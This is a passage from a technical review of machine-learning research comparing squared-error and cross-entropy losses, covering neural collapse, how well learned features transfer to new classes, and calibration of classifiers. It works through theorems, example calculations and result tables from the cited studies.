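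A rough calculation shows why depth helps. If a network moves its features a fixed distance through L residual blocks, each block only has to add a small change. With one weight matrix per block, each matrix can have a size proportional to 1/L. Weight decay penalizes squared size, so the total penalty is proportional to L × 1/L² = 1/L, which vanishes as the network gets deeper. Weight decay then barely constrains the features, as the simpler model assumes. With two weight matrices per block, their product has to be about 1/L, so each has a size of about 1/√L and the total penalty no longer vanishes. Súkeník and colleagues' theorem for blocks with two matrices therefore requires the weight decay to shrink towards zero.

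In their experiments on image networks, deeper networks also collapsed more. But the proof assumes equally large classes, the same label for identical inputs, and LayerNorm, a type of normalization that ResNet-50 does not use. It also applies only to the best possible weights, which training may not find.

### Why a shared optimum leaves the transfer gap unexplained

If both losses have the same collapsed optimum, that optimum cannot explain why features trained with squared error transfer so much worse. As far as the theory applies to these networks, the difference must come from how close each loss brings them to collapse before training stops. Zhou and colleagues warn that the shared optimum does not make the two losses "equally good" at producing collapse in practice.

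Kornblith and colleagues stopped training their ImageNet networks at the epoch with the best held-out accuracy, well before the stage that the theory describes. At that point, neither the squared-error nor the cross-entropy networks had fitted all the training images. The squared-error networks fitted them less closely, yet their classes were far more tightly clustered.

*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that cross-entropy does not reach neural collapse in practice because it leaves "radial degrees of freedom unconstrained". A radial change makes a feature vector longer or shorter without changing its direction. Once an image is classified correctly, lengthening its feature vector this way lowers cross-entropy.

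### Fixed targets and fading gradients

The most likely explanation for the difference is that squared error penalizes any departure from a fixed target, whereas cross-entropy is nearly the same for all outputs well on the correct side of the decision boundary. This explanation is inferred from the formulas and is not a tested result.

Take two photographs of class 1 with the logits (10, 0, 0) and (14, 2, −3), and let the squared-error target be (10, 0, 0), as it would be with M = 10. Cross-entropy is 0.00009 for the first photograph and 0.000006 for the second, so it is practically zero for both. Squared error is 0 for the first. For the second it is

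(4² + 2² + 3²)/3 = 9.67

with a gradient of (2.67, 1.33, −2). Squared error therefore moves the second photograph's logits towards those of the first. Under cross-entropy no component of the gradient is larger than 0.0001 for either photograph, so they can stay where they are. Since the logits are a linear function of the features, two photographs with different logits must also have different features.

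The contrast is just as large with 1,000 classes. Suppose a cross-entropy network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly, so each wrong class gets about 0.00001. Raising one wrong logit by 5 increases the loss by about 0.0015. With the settings that Kornblith and colleagues used for squared error, moving one wrong logit from 0 to 5 increases the loss by 0.25 (10 × 5²/1,000), even though 5 is a much smaller share of the squared-error target of 60 than of the cross-entropy network's gap between correct and wrong logits, which is about 11.5.

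Under cross-entropy, class separation peaks early and later falls, as we would expect if the pressure on well-classified images fades.

Like squared error, label smoothing has a finite target. With the usual 10% smoothing, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by 9.1. But label smoothing produces only slightly tighter clusters than plain cross-entropy, so a finite target alone does not explain why squared error's clusters are so tight. The difference probably comes from how steeply the loss rises around the target. Near the optimum, the curvature with respect to a wrong logit is about 0.0001 under label smoothing and 0.02 under Kornblith and colleagues' squared error.

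The logit penalty provides more direct support. It adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared logits to ordinary cross-entropy, so it pulls every logit towards zero with a quadratic penalty, as squared error does for the wrong logits. It raised class separation well above plain cross-entropy, though not to the level of squared error. However, an extra penalty on the last layer's weights had nearly as large an effect without acting on the logits directly, so a quadratic penalty on the logits is not the only way to tighten clusters.

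### What rescaling changes

Collapse can be slow even with a fixed target. Zhou and colleagues plotted the losses for a single feature vector, with the last layer already in its ideal arrangement, and varied the vector's length s and its angle θ from the weights of the correct class. Only the angle affects the predicted class. Plain squared error was steep in length but flat in angle. Cross-entropy and squared error with a large target M were both steeper in angle over a large region.

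A simplified case shows the role of M. With two classes whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the logits are s cos θ and s sin θ. The sum of squared errors from the target (M, 0) is

s² − 2sM cos θ + M²

and its slope with respect to the angle is 2sM sin θ. At the same feature length, raising M from 1 to 30 makes the loss 30 times steeper in the direction that matters for classification.

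Zhou and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. Increasing either M or the extra weight on the correct class produced more collapse and higher training and test accuracy. They caution that their plots reduce a problem with a huge number of variables to two. Still, the experiment suggests that the strong clustering on ImageNet depends on rescaling, and that plain squared error might have produced much less.

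### Directions that the last layer ignores

The fixed-target argument covers only feature differences that change the logits. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate features feed only 1,000 logits, so at any point in training the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. Neither loss has any gradient in these directions. In the unconstrained features model, the penalty on feature length removes variation in these directions. In a real network, weight decay may do so indirectly, and Kornblith and colleagues used the same weight decay for every loss.

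Class separation (R²) covers all 2,048 directions, so its high value under squared error means that the ignored directions also had little relative variation left. The large target of 60 may have pushed the class averages so far apart that the remaining variation became small by comparison. The sparse activations may also have contributed, but no experiment has separated these effects.

### How close the ImageNet networks came to collapse

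Kornblith and colleagues measured the first three properties of neural collapse directly. Every measure in the table would be zero in a fully collapsed network.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | Logit penalty | Cosine softmax | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes relative to spread between them | 21.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| Variation in the length of class averages | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.448 |
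| Average departure of cosines from −1/(K − 1) | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| Mismatch between weights and class averages | 0.918 | 0.481 | 0.302 | 0.647 |

Squared error is closest to collapse on two of the four measures. Its relative within-class spread is about 63 times smaller than cross-entropy's, and the angles between its class averages are almost exactly those of a simplex. Relative within-class spread shows a larger contrast between the losses than R² does because it compares within-class and between-class spread separately in each direction. Variation within a class therefore counts heavily in directions where the class averages differ only slightly, and cross-entropy evidently leaves a lot of variation in those directions.

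Squared error does not produce the most collapse on the other two measures. The lengths of its class averages vary by about 45% of their mean, more than under any other loss in the study, although the theory predicts equal lengths. The mismatch between weights and class averages corresponds to an overall cosine of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for cross-entropy and 0.85 for cosine softmax. The squared-error networks therefore came close to the ideal angles and tight clusters but did not reach the complete optimum.

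These results support the claim that squared error came closer to variability collapse on ImageNet, but they do not isolate the cause. Cosine softmax has no fixed target for its logits and still reduced the relative spread from 21.2 to 1.3. But it limits how far apart the logits can be, which may keep its gradients from fading in the same way. A cleaner test would use a version of squared error that does not penalize a correct logit above its target or a wrong logit below zero. If fixed targets cause the clustering, training with this version should weaken it.

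The pattern also may not hold in every system. In Harun and colleagues' VGG17 networks, squared error did not give tighter clusters before the projection head.

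## Whether collapsed features help or hurt on new classes

Tight clusters can explain the transfer gap only if they hurt transfer to new classes, and researchers disagree about whether they do. One group argued in 2021 that neural collapse is the reason pretrained features work on classes the network has never seen. A year later, another group reported that more collapse was associated with worse transfer. Both trained their networks with cross-entropy, so the dispute is about collapse, not the choice of loss.

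### The case that collapse carries over

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, wanted to explain few-shot learning, in which a classifier has to learn new classes from one or five labelled images of each. They measure how well the features separate two classes with

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class averages)

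If both classes have variance 1 and their averages are 10 apart, V is 0.01. Under neural collapse, V goes to zero on the training images.

Their argument has three steps. If V is small on the training images of two classes, it is also small on new images of those classes, up to an error that shrinks as the number of training images grows. They then treat whole classes as data points and assume that the source classes and the new classes are random draws from the same pool. The expected V for two new classes is then at most the average V for the source classes, plus terms that shrink roughly like 1/√l, where l is the number of source classes. Finally, a small V makes the new classes easy to learn. With k new classes and n labelled images of each, a classifier that picks the nearest class average has an expected error of at most

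16 · (k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n)

This guarantee is loose. With five classes and five images of each, the limit is 76.8 × V, which improves on random guessing (80% error) only if V is below about 0.01. If the features of each class spread equally in all directions, the limit falls to about 13 × V for a network with many features. The terms that shrink with l also have in their denominators the smallest distance between any two class averages, including those of the new classes. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this distance is large enough.

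In the experiments, they trained convolutional networks with cross-entropy on 5 to 60 source classes. They kept the features fixed and fitted a ridge regression, a linear classifier trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights, to random tasks with five new classes. With one labelled image per class, accuracy was 58.1% on Mini-ImageNet and 68.8% on CIFAR-FS. With five, it was 72.0% and 81.5%. Random guessing gives 20%. Networks trained on more source classes had a lower V on the new classes and higher few-shot accuracy, as the theory predicts.

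However, the networks that transferred best were less collapsed on their own training classes. They were trained on more source classes, which were harder to fit, so V on those classes was higher. To avoid overfitting to the source classes, Galanti and colleagues also tried choosing a network from the first 60 epochs instead of averaging over epochs 90 to 100. Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Most of these gains are not much larger than the margins of error, but they fit the idea that the last stage of training makes features less useful for new classes.

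### Train collapse and test collapse

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that the literature had mixed up several kinds of collapse:

- **Train collapse.** As training continues on a fixed training set, all training images of a class converge on one point.
- **Weak test collapse.** New images also converge on one of these few points, though possibly the wrong one.
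- **Strong test collapse.** Each new image converges on the point of its most probable class.

Strong test collapse is practically impossible, because its definition requires it to hold for training sets of any size. Even a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as any classifier could.

Hui and colleagues used cross-entropy to train three types of network on five image datasets. The features of training images collapsed in many cases, but those of test images never did. When the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of features within classes fell on test images and rose on training images.

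Galanti and colleagues showed that V on new data falls as the training data grow. This is not test collapse by these definitions, which require V to vanish for a fixed training set. In their experiments, V stayed relatively large on the new classes of every dataset except EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters.

Full test collapse would remove the information that features need for finer distinctions. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and every image lands on one of two points. A new classifier trained on these features to separate all ten classes can only assign one class to each point, so it gets at most two of the ten classes right, an accuracy of 20%. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that collapsed features lose information needed for tasks such as image segmentation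 or generation.

Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this case. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell animals from objects on 20,000 images from eight CIFAR-10 classes and saved copies at different stages of training. They then fine-tuned each copy on 10,000 other images, with all eight classes as labels. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network to tell odd from even digits on 1,000 MNIST images, then fine-tuned it on 500 others to recognize all ten digits. In both experiments, the copies with more train collapse were less accurate after fine-tuning.

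The evidence has weaknesses. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, so the experiment does not separate collapse from other effects of long training. The MNIST test set had only 100 images, and Hui and colleagues reported the best test accuracy over all the learning rates they tried. But the harm remained after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning nearly removed the gap between the losses on ImageNet. Training on two broad classes may preserve less fine detail in the earlier layers than training on 1,000 classes does.

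### How far both can be right

The two groups studied different kinds of transfer:

| | Galanti and colleagues | Hui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source classes | 5 to 60 | 2 |
| New classes | other classes from the same pool | subdivisions of the source classes |
| Collapse measured on | source and new classes | source training images |
| Use of the features | fixed, with few labelled images | fine-tuned on 500 or 10,000 images |

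Hui and colleagues' experiment does not refute Galanti and colleagues' theorem, because it does not meet the theorem's assumptions. If the features of cats and horses both converge on the "animal" point, the distance between their averages approaches zero and the theorem's bound grows without limit.

The relationship between collapse and transfer also depends on which images are used to measure collapse. Li and colleagues took public networks pretrained on ImageNet and found that those with tighter clusters on the new task's images had higher linear transfer accuracy. Tighter clusters also went with higher accuracy across the layers of a single network. When collapse was measured on the source images, the relationship was less regular. In ResNet-50 networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, a larger within-class spread went with better transfer to CIFAR-10, but only up to a relative spread of about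 1. In another experiment, the trend continued beyond 2. More spread cannot always be better, because the features of a network with random weights vary a lot within each class but hardly separate the classes.

Tight clusters on the new task are therefore useful when they come from features that already suit it. They are less informative after fine-tuning because a network can also produce them by memorizing its new training images. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 on pictures of aircraft, relative within-class spread fell from 19.8 to 0.25 and accuracy rose from 44.8% with linear transfer to 83.5%. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, spread also fell, from 1.49 to 0.12, but accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 86.3%.

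Few-shot learning may not need complete collapse even on the new classes. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that features learned without labels need a small spread within each class only along the directions that separate the new classes. Variation in other directions can remain and may be useful for other tasks.

The ImageNet networks were trained on many source classes, as Galanti and colleagues require. But Stanford Cars and Birdsnap, on which squared error did very badly, resemble Hui and colleagues' experiment because they split categories that ImageNet treats as one or covers only in part.

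### Geometric complexity

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, extend Galanti and colleagues' argument and make its main condition explicit. They define the geometric complexity of a feature map f as

GC = average over inputs of ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel. GC is low if small changes to an image barely change its features.

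Low GC limits how much the features can vary. For f(x) = ax in one dimension, GC is a² and the feature's variance is a² times the input's. For more complicated maps, Munn and colleagues assume a Poincaré inequality, under which the variance of the features is at most a constant c times GC. Dividing by the squared distances between class averages gives an upper limit on V. The division is needed because halving every feature cuts GC to a quarter without separating the classes any better.

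In Munn and colleagues' experiments, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties all lowered GC and increased collapse. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-FS, the same changes during pretraining also tightened clusters on new classes and raised accuracy with five labelled images per class. The size of the theoretical limit is harder to judge, because they estimated c (about 1,000) from their own measurements of collapse.

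The limit carries over to new classes only if the source labels are at least as fine as the new ones. Specifically, Munn and colleagues require each new class to be an equal mixture of source classes, as "dog" is roughly a mixture of ImageNet's dog breeds. Each new class's average then lies at the centre of a group of source-class averages, and collapse keeps these centres apart. Munn and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

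Hui and colleagues went in the opposite direction, from a broad class, "animal", to narrower ones such as "cat" and "horse". A network that learns "sports car" and then has to name the model faces the same kind of task. Collapse can therefore help when the new labels merge old classes and hurt when they split them. This interpretation reconciles the two sets of results, but no one appears to have tested it by trying the same collapsed network on both merged and split classes.

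### Collapse as a way to detect unfamiliar images

Collapse may also help a classifier in use flag images that belong to none of its classes, instead of forcing them into one. If the known classes form compact clusters, unfamiliar images are more likely to fall outside them.

Harun and colleagues found that, in a VGG17 network, layers with more collapse on the training classes were better at detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) and worse for transfer (−0.60). They therefore use the encoder for transfer and a fixed projection head, whose weights have the simplex arrangement, for detection. A term in the loss spreads the encoder's features by pushing each image's features away from their nearest neighbour.

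They score detection by setting a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counting the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Random guessing gives an error of 95%. The table gives averages over eight datasets:

| Network | Transfer error, standard | Transfer error, modified | Detection error, standard | Detection error, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 94.9 | 65.1 |
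| ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 97.4 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.7 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 83.2 |

Detection improved on all three networks, but transfer improved substantially only on VGG17. Much of that improvement may have come from Harun and colleagues' switch from batch normalization to group normalization, which does not depend on the other images in the batch. When they restored batch normalization, VGG17's transfer error rose from 41.9% to 52.0%, whereas removing the term that spreads the features raised it only to 44.6%. Batch normalization also made the encoder more collapsed, but it changes much else about training, so the experiment does not show that collapse caused the extra error.

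Squared error did worse on both sides of the trade-off in the VGG17 comparison of the two losses. Its detection error was 71.8%, against 65.1% for cross-entropy, and it transferred much worse. Its features in the head were slightly less collapsed, which is consistent with the weaker detection.

### When the loss changes and the data stay the same

The experiments so far change the classes between training and reuse. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that fixed features can fail even when the images and labels stay the same and only the loss changes.

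Each loss requires a network to distinguish between certain inputs and lets it ignore other differences. Take two images that belong to class 1 with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99. For accuracy alone, the best prediction is class 1 in both cases, so the network can treat the images as identical. Under log loss (cross-entropy), the best predictions are 0.51 and 0.99, so it has to distinguish between them. Sevetlidis calls the grouping of inputs by best prediction the Bayes quotient of the loss. A representation is minimal for a loss if it preserves this grouping and nothing more.

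It follows that a minimal representation for one loss is inadequate for any loss that requires strictly finer distinctions. No new classifier can repair it, however complex, because the classifier receives the same input for images that need different predictions. For log loss, the damage has an exact size:

extra loss = I(Y; X | h(X))

This is the information that the input X gives about the label Y beyond what the representation h(X) already gives.

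Sevetlidis checks the formula on artificial data in which a factor S determines which of two classes is more likely and a factor T determines how likely that class is, from 55% to 95%. A classifier that sees both factors and one that sees only S are each right 75% of the time. But the log loss is 0.504 with both factors and 0.562 with S alone, a difference of 0.058, as the formula predicts.

Trained networks lose less information than this worst case. In a similar set-up, Sevetlidis trained a network with hinge loss, which only requires the correct class to outscore the others by a margin, and limited its representation to a single noisy number. With the representation fixed, a new classifier reached a log loss of 0.516, compared with 0.499 for a network trained on the full input and 0.562 for a predictor given only S. Fine-tuning lowered the log loss to 0.500. As on ImageNet, the input still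 contained the information that the fixed features had lost.

The test on real photographs is harder to interpret. It uses CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Features trained on the majority label predicted the spread of human answers worse than features trained on that spread (a divergence of 0.79 against 0.62). But they were also less accurate on the majority label (70.1% against 76.5%), so some of the difference may be due to generally weaker features.

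### What this implies for squared error and cross-entropy

Applying this theory to the two losses is an inference, not one of Sevetlidis's results. At the ideal optimum, both losses require the full list of class probabilities. The rescaled squared error used on ImageNet distorts the probabilities, but each output still corresponds to exactly one probability, so no distinction is lost. The two losses therefore have the same Bayes quotient, and a minimal representation for one is also minimal for the other. This means that, at the ideal optimum, the transfer gap can't be explained by squared error requiring fewer distinctions than cross-entropy and its features retaining less as a result.

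Neither loss requires a representation to keep all the information that new classes may need. If two photographs show different models of sports car but have identical ImageNet class probabilities, the best output under either loss is the same for both. A minimal representation, which keeps only the information needed for the best output, therefore gives them the same value, and no classifier trained on it could tell the two models apart from these photographs. If every ImageNet photograph had one unambiguous label, the minimal representation would have only 1,000 distinct values, one per class, as in complete collapse.

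The training loss therefore does not require the features to carry any information about the model of a car. Cross-entropy features transfer well because real networks keep a lot of this information anyway, and the squared-error networks evidently kept less of it in a form that a linear classifier could use. The theory does not explain this difference because it describes the best predictions, not how training reaches them. The cause must lie in the training process. One possible cause is squared error's fixed targets, which keep pulling images of a class together after the network has classified them correctly.

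One of Sevetlidis's experiments suggests that the surplus can depend on the loss. Networks were trained on simple drawings of three shapes, with labels that depended on position and size but not on shape. A small classifier then identified the shape from the networks' fixed eight-number representations 46.7% of the time after training with log loss and 44.5% after training with hinge loss, compared with about 33% for guessing. The difference is small, comes from three runs per loss, and may be partly due to noise that Sevetlidis added to some of the hinge-loss networks. The experiment did not include squared error.

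## Calibration when squared error is read directly: Hu and colleagues

Some of the evidence on calibration favours squared error. In the 2022 conference version of *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues report a lower expected calibration error (ECE) for squared error than for cross-entropy on two image datasets. They also prove that very wide networks trained with squared error recover the true class probabilities, and argue that networks trained with cross-entropy cannot. The measured advantage looks real for the networks they tested, but their argument against cross-entropy does not explain it.

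The calibration result depends on how probabilities are computed from the network's outputs. Hu and colleagues use the outputs directly as probabilities, whereas Hui and colleagues and *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) apply a softmax to the outputs of squared-error networks and find squared error worse calibrated than cross-entropy.

### From output vector to probabilities

Hu and colleagues train with simplex codes and read the probability of class k as [(K − 1) · (f · v_k) + 1] / K, where f is the output and v_k is the code of class k. The formula follows from the best possible output, the average of the targets weighted by the true class probabilities η:

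f = η_1 v_1 + … + η_K v_K

Now take the inner product of both sides with v_k. The code of class k has an inner product of 1 with itself and −1/(K − 1) with every other code, and the other classes have a total probability of 1 − η_k, so

f · v_k = η_k − (1 − η_k)/(K − 1) = (Kη_k − 1)/(K − 1)

Solving for η_k gives the read-out.

Suppose three classes have the codes (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a blurred photograph has true class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best output is the average of the codes weighted by these probabilities, which is (0.55, 0.087). Its inner products with the codes are 0.55, −0.20 and −0.35. The read-out converts these to (2 × 0.55 + 1)/3 = 0.70, (−0.40 + 1)/3 = 0.20 and (−0.70 + 1)/3 = 0.10, which are the true probabilities.

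The formula gives values outside 0 to 1 whenever a trained network's output lies outside the triangle whose corners are the three codes. For example, the output (−0.8, 0) is shorter than any code but gives −0.20, 0.60 and 0.60. ECE uses only the largest probability, so negative values for the other classes do not affect it, but a confidence above 1 does. Hu and colleagues do not explain how they treated such cases.

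Hu and colleagues also recommend longer codes when there are many classes, for instance of length K instead of 1, because these gave better results in their experiments. With codes of length K, the outputs are K times larger, so the user has to divide them by K before applying the formula.

### The measurements

Hu and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times with each loss:

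| Dataset and network | Accuracy, cross-entropy (%) | Accuracy, squared error (%) | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.15 | 95.04 | 0.028 | 0.0097 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 79.82 | 78.91 | 0.094 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 93.94 | 95.02 | not reported | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 77.89 | 79.65 | not reported | not reported |

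On CIFAR-10, squared error cuts the ECE by about two thirds at almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it cuts the ECE by just over a quarter but lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, and the network is still noticeably miscalibrated. The standard deviation across runs is at most 0.005 for each ECE, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain either reduction.

The ECE on CIFAR-10 is lower than one might expect. Squared error pulls the output for every training image towards its code, which means a confidence of 1. If the network were also that confident on test images, its ECE would be about 0.05, because it gets 5% of them wrong. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the measured ECE, so it must lie between about 94% and 96% on test images. Outputs on new images evidently fall short of the codes by enough to bring average confidence roughly in line with accuracy.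 Nothing in the loss guarantees this, and it may not hold for other networks or datasets.

The comparison involved little tuning. Hu and colleagues tried two combinations of learning rate and batch size and left all other settings at their defaults, including the weight decay, which limits how large the logits can grow. At the higher learning rate, the squared-error ResNets did no better than guessing (10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100), so those networks had only one usable setting. Squared error's 1.8-point lead with the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 also depends on the learning rate, because it compares squared error at the higher rate with cross-entropy at the lower one. With both at the lower rate, the accuracies were 77.96% and 77.89%.

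The lack of temperature scaling is a more serious gap for calibration, because it might have removed much of the cross-entropy networks' overconfidence. The experiment therefore supports squared error for someone who will use the network's probabilities uncorrected, but it doesn't show that squared error would still be ahead after this routine correction to the cross-entropy network.

Each test image has a single label, so ECE can only compare confidence with accuracy over groups of images. To compare individual predictions with the truth, Hu and colleagues also used artificial data with known probabilities. They drew 8,000 points from a square, labelled each at random with a probability that depended on its distance from the centre, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. Over 40 repetitions, the networks trained with squared error had a lower average error in their predicted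 probabilities than those trained with cross-entropy. In the one run for which Hu and colleagues report figures, the largest error was 0.188 with squared error and 0.287 with cross-entropy, although the two networks misclassified nearly the same share of points (16.7% and 16.4%).

This result agrees with the image experiments, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers chose each loss's weight penalty by misclassification rate, which may not give the best calibration for either loss. Their printed formula for the true probability, sin(√2 · π · ‖x‖), is also negative over about 61% of the square, so it can't be exactly the one they used.

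### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns two classes, labeled +1 and −1, where the true probability η(x) of the first class is strictly between 0 and 1 for some inputs. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, with far more hidden units than there are training examples. Gradient descent trains the hidden layer with squared error and a penalty on large weights. Because the network is so wide, each weight barely moves during training, and the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

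With n training examples and inputs in d dimensions (scaled to length 1), the theorem is

largest value of |(f(x) + 1)/2 − η(x)| over all inputs x = O(n^(−1/(4d − 2)))

with high probability. The left-hand side is the worst error in probability anywhere in the input space. Making it small is much harder than making ECE small, since a classifier can have an ECE of zero and still be far from the true probability everywhere.

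The guarantee requires the true probability to be a function that these networks can represent. Hu and colleagues also assume that the complexity of the trained network stays below a fixed limit as the amount of data grows. They consider this assumption mild because training is short, but they do not prove it. The theorem states only an upper limit on how densely inputs can cluster, but the proof in the 2021 version also uses a lower limit. This makes sense because no method can find the probability in a region without examples.

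The guaranteed rate is very slow. Halving the bound requires 2^(4d − 2) times as much data:

| Input dimension d | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| 3 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as much |
| 5 | n^(−1/18) | about 262,000 times as much |
| 10 | n^(−1/38) | about 275 billion times as much |

A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and the corresponding factor has about 3,700 digits. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may fall much faster, particularly if the data have a simpler structure than their dimension suggests. But the theorem cannot explain why a network trained on 50,000 photographs was well calibrated.

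Much of the slowness comes from bounding the error at the worst possible input. The proof first bounds the average squared error, which falls like n^(−d/(2d − 1)). In three dimensions, halving the typical error takes about ten times as much data. To bound the largest error, the proof uses an inequality that raises the typical error to the power 1/d, so halving that bound takes about 1,000 times as much data.

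### The claim that cross-entropy cannot do the same

Hu and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee "doesn't hold for cross-entropy". The ideal output under cross-entropy is log(η/(1 − η)), whose magnitude goes to infinity as η approaches 0 or 1. They argue that in practice people limit a network's complexity, so its outputs stay between −C and C for some constant C. The highest probability the network can express is e^C/(1 + e^C), so it gives the wrong probability for any input whose true probability is higher, however much data there is.

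The argument is valid for a fixed C, but the resulting error is tiny unless C is small. For C = 10, the highest possible probability is 0.99995, so the limit causes an error of at most about 0.00005. For C = 5, the error is at most 0.007. The measured gap in ECE on CIFAR-10 is 0.018, and a limit on the outputs could cause an error that large in a two-class problem only if C were about 4 or less. If the true probabilities all lie between 0.01 and 0.99, any C above 4.6 causes no error.

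The argument also fails to explain the kind of error Hu and colleagues found. Their cross-entropy networks were overconfident, whereas a limit on the outputs makes a network underconfident, because it cannot assign any class a probability near 1.

C can also change with the amount of data, as the network's width and weight penalty already can in the squared-error theorem. If C grows even as slowly as log n, the error it causes is at most 1/(n + 1), which shrinks far faster than that theorem's bound.

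When η is near 0 or 1, even large errors in the cross-entropy output change the resulting probability little. The ideal output changes steeply with η there, which may make it hard to estimate, but the function that converts it back to a probability is nearly flat. For η = 0.99, the ideal output is 4.6, and an output of 3.6 still gives a probability of 0.973.

A result published before Hu and colleagues' paper refutes the broad claim that cross-entropy networks cannot recover the true probabilities. In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) studied the same type of network, with one wide hidden layer of ReLUs, trained with the two-class form of cross-entropy. They prove that if training stops early enough, the network's probabilities converge to the true ones as the data, the width and the training time grow, however irregular the true probability function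 is. The convergence is in average squared error, which allows large errors on a shrinking set of inputs, so in that respect the result is weaker than the squared-error theorem.

Both results depend on stopping the network from fitting noisy labels exactly, which Ji and colleagues do with early stopping and Hu and colleagues do with a weight penalty. Ji and colleagues also show that, for inputs with a single dimension, a classifier's error rate stays above the best possible, no matter how much data it has, if its outputs match every noisy label exactly and keep the same sign between neighbouring examples with the same label. The proof doesn't depend on the training loss. A network that reaches zero squared error on labels of +1 and −1 matches every label exactly, so using squared error doesn't by itself prevent this problem.

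More recent theory treats the two losses almost alike. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study kernel models, which resemble very wide networks, trained with a penalty on complexity. The ordinary binned ECE is numerically unstable, so they use the smooth calibration error, which measures how strongly a model's errors correlate with any slowly varying function of its predictions. For a fixed penalty, the part of their bound that depends on the number of training examples, n, shrinks like n^(−1/4) under either loss and in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. This guarantee is weaker than one that every probability is recovered, but it is closer to what ECE measures.

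Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove that with enough data, hidden units and training steps, two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy can bring both the smooth calibration error and the misclassification rate below any chosen level. They assume that a clear margin separates the classes, which in effect makes the true probabilities 0 or 1. By Hu and colleagues' argument, cross-entropy should fail at exactly those values.

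The better calibration of the squared-error networks therefore needs another explanation. It may arise because cross-entropy keeps falling as logits grow on training images that the network already classifies correctly, whereas squared error has a fixed target. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would apply to finite training runs, not to what each loss can achieve with unlimited data.

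### Robustness

Hu and colleagues also report that squared error makes networks more robust to small pixel changes designed to cause mistakes, but most of this advantage disappears under a stronger attack. With changes of at most 2/255 per colour value, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 30.5% accuracy with squared error and 8.8% with cross-entropy against a standard gradient-based attack. Against AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, it kept 4.1% and 2.7%. When the researchers trained the networks on such altered images, squared error led by about 3 points under AutoAttack. In the 2021 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues also cite an early manuscript of the ImageNet study by Kornblith and colleagues as evidence that squared error is more robust to unfamiliar kinds of images, but they do not mention how badly the fixed features transferred to new tasks.

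## Calibration when squared error is read through a softmax

Contrary to Hu and colleagues, Hui and colleagues usually found in the squentropy paper that networks trained with squared error were worse calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy, in one case by 73 points of ECE. They trained networks on language, speech and image tasks, with five random starts per loss. They computed ECE using a softmax, but had trained the squared-error networks without one.

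| Task and network | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, squared error | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 97.7 | 97.7 | 1.6 | 75.0 |
| text20 (programming questions by topic), BERT | 80.8 | 80.8 | 16.2 | 69.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers), VGG | 93.7 | 92.5 | 5.7 | 65.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 77.0 | 74.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
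| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 76.7 | 76.5 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| QQP (pairs of similar questions), BERT | 88.9 | 88.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

ECE values are given as percentages. Cross-entropy is better calibrated in 26 of the 32 ECE entries, and squared error in the other 6. Two speech models appear twice, once for each kind of error rate, so counting each network once gives 24 to 6.

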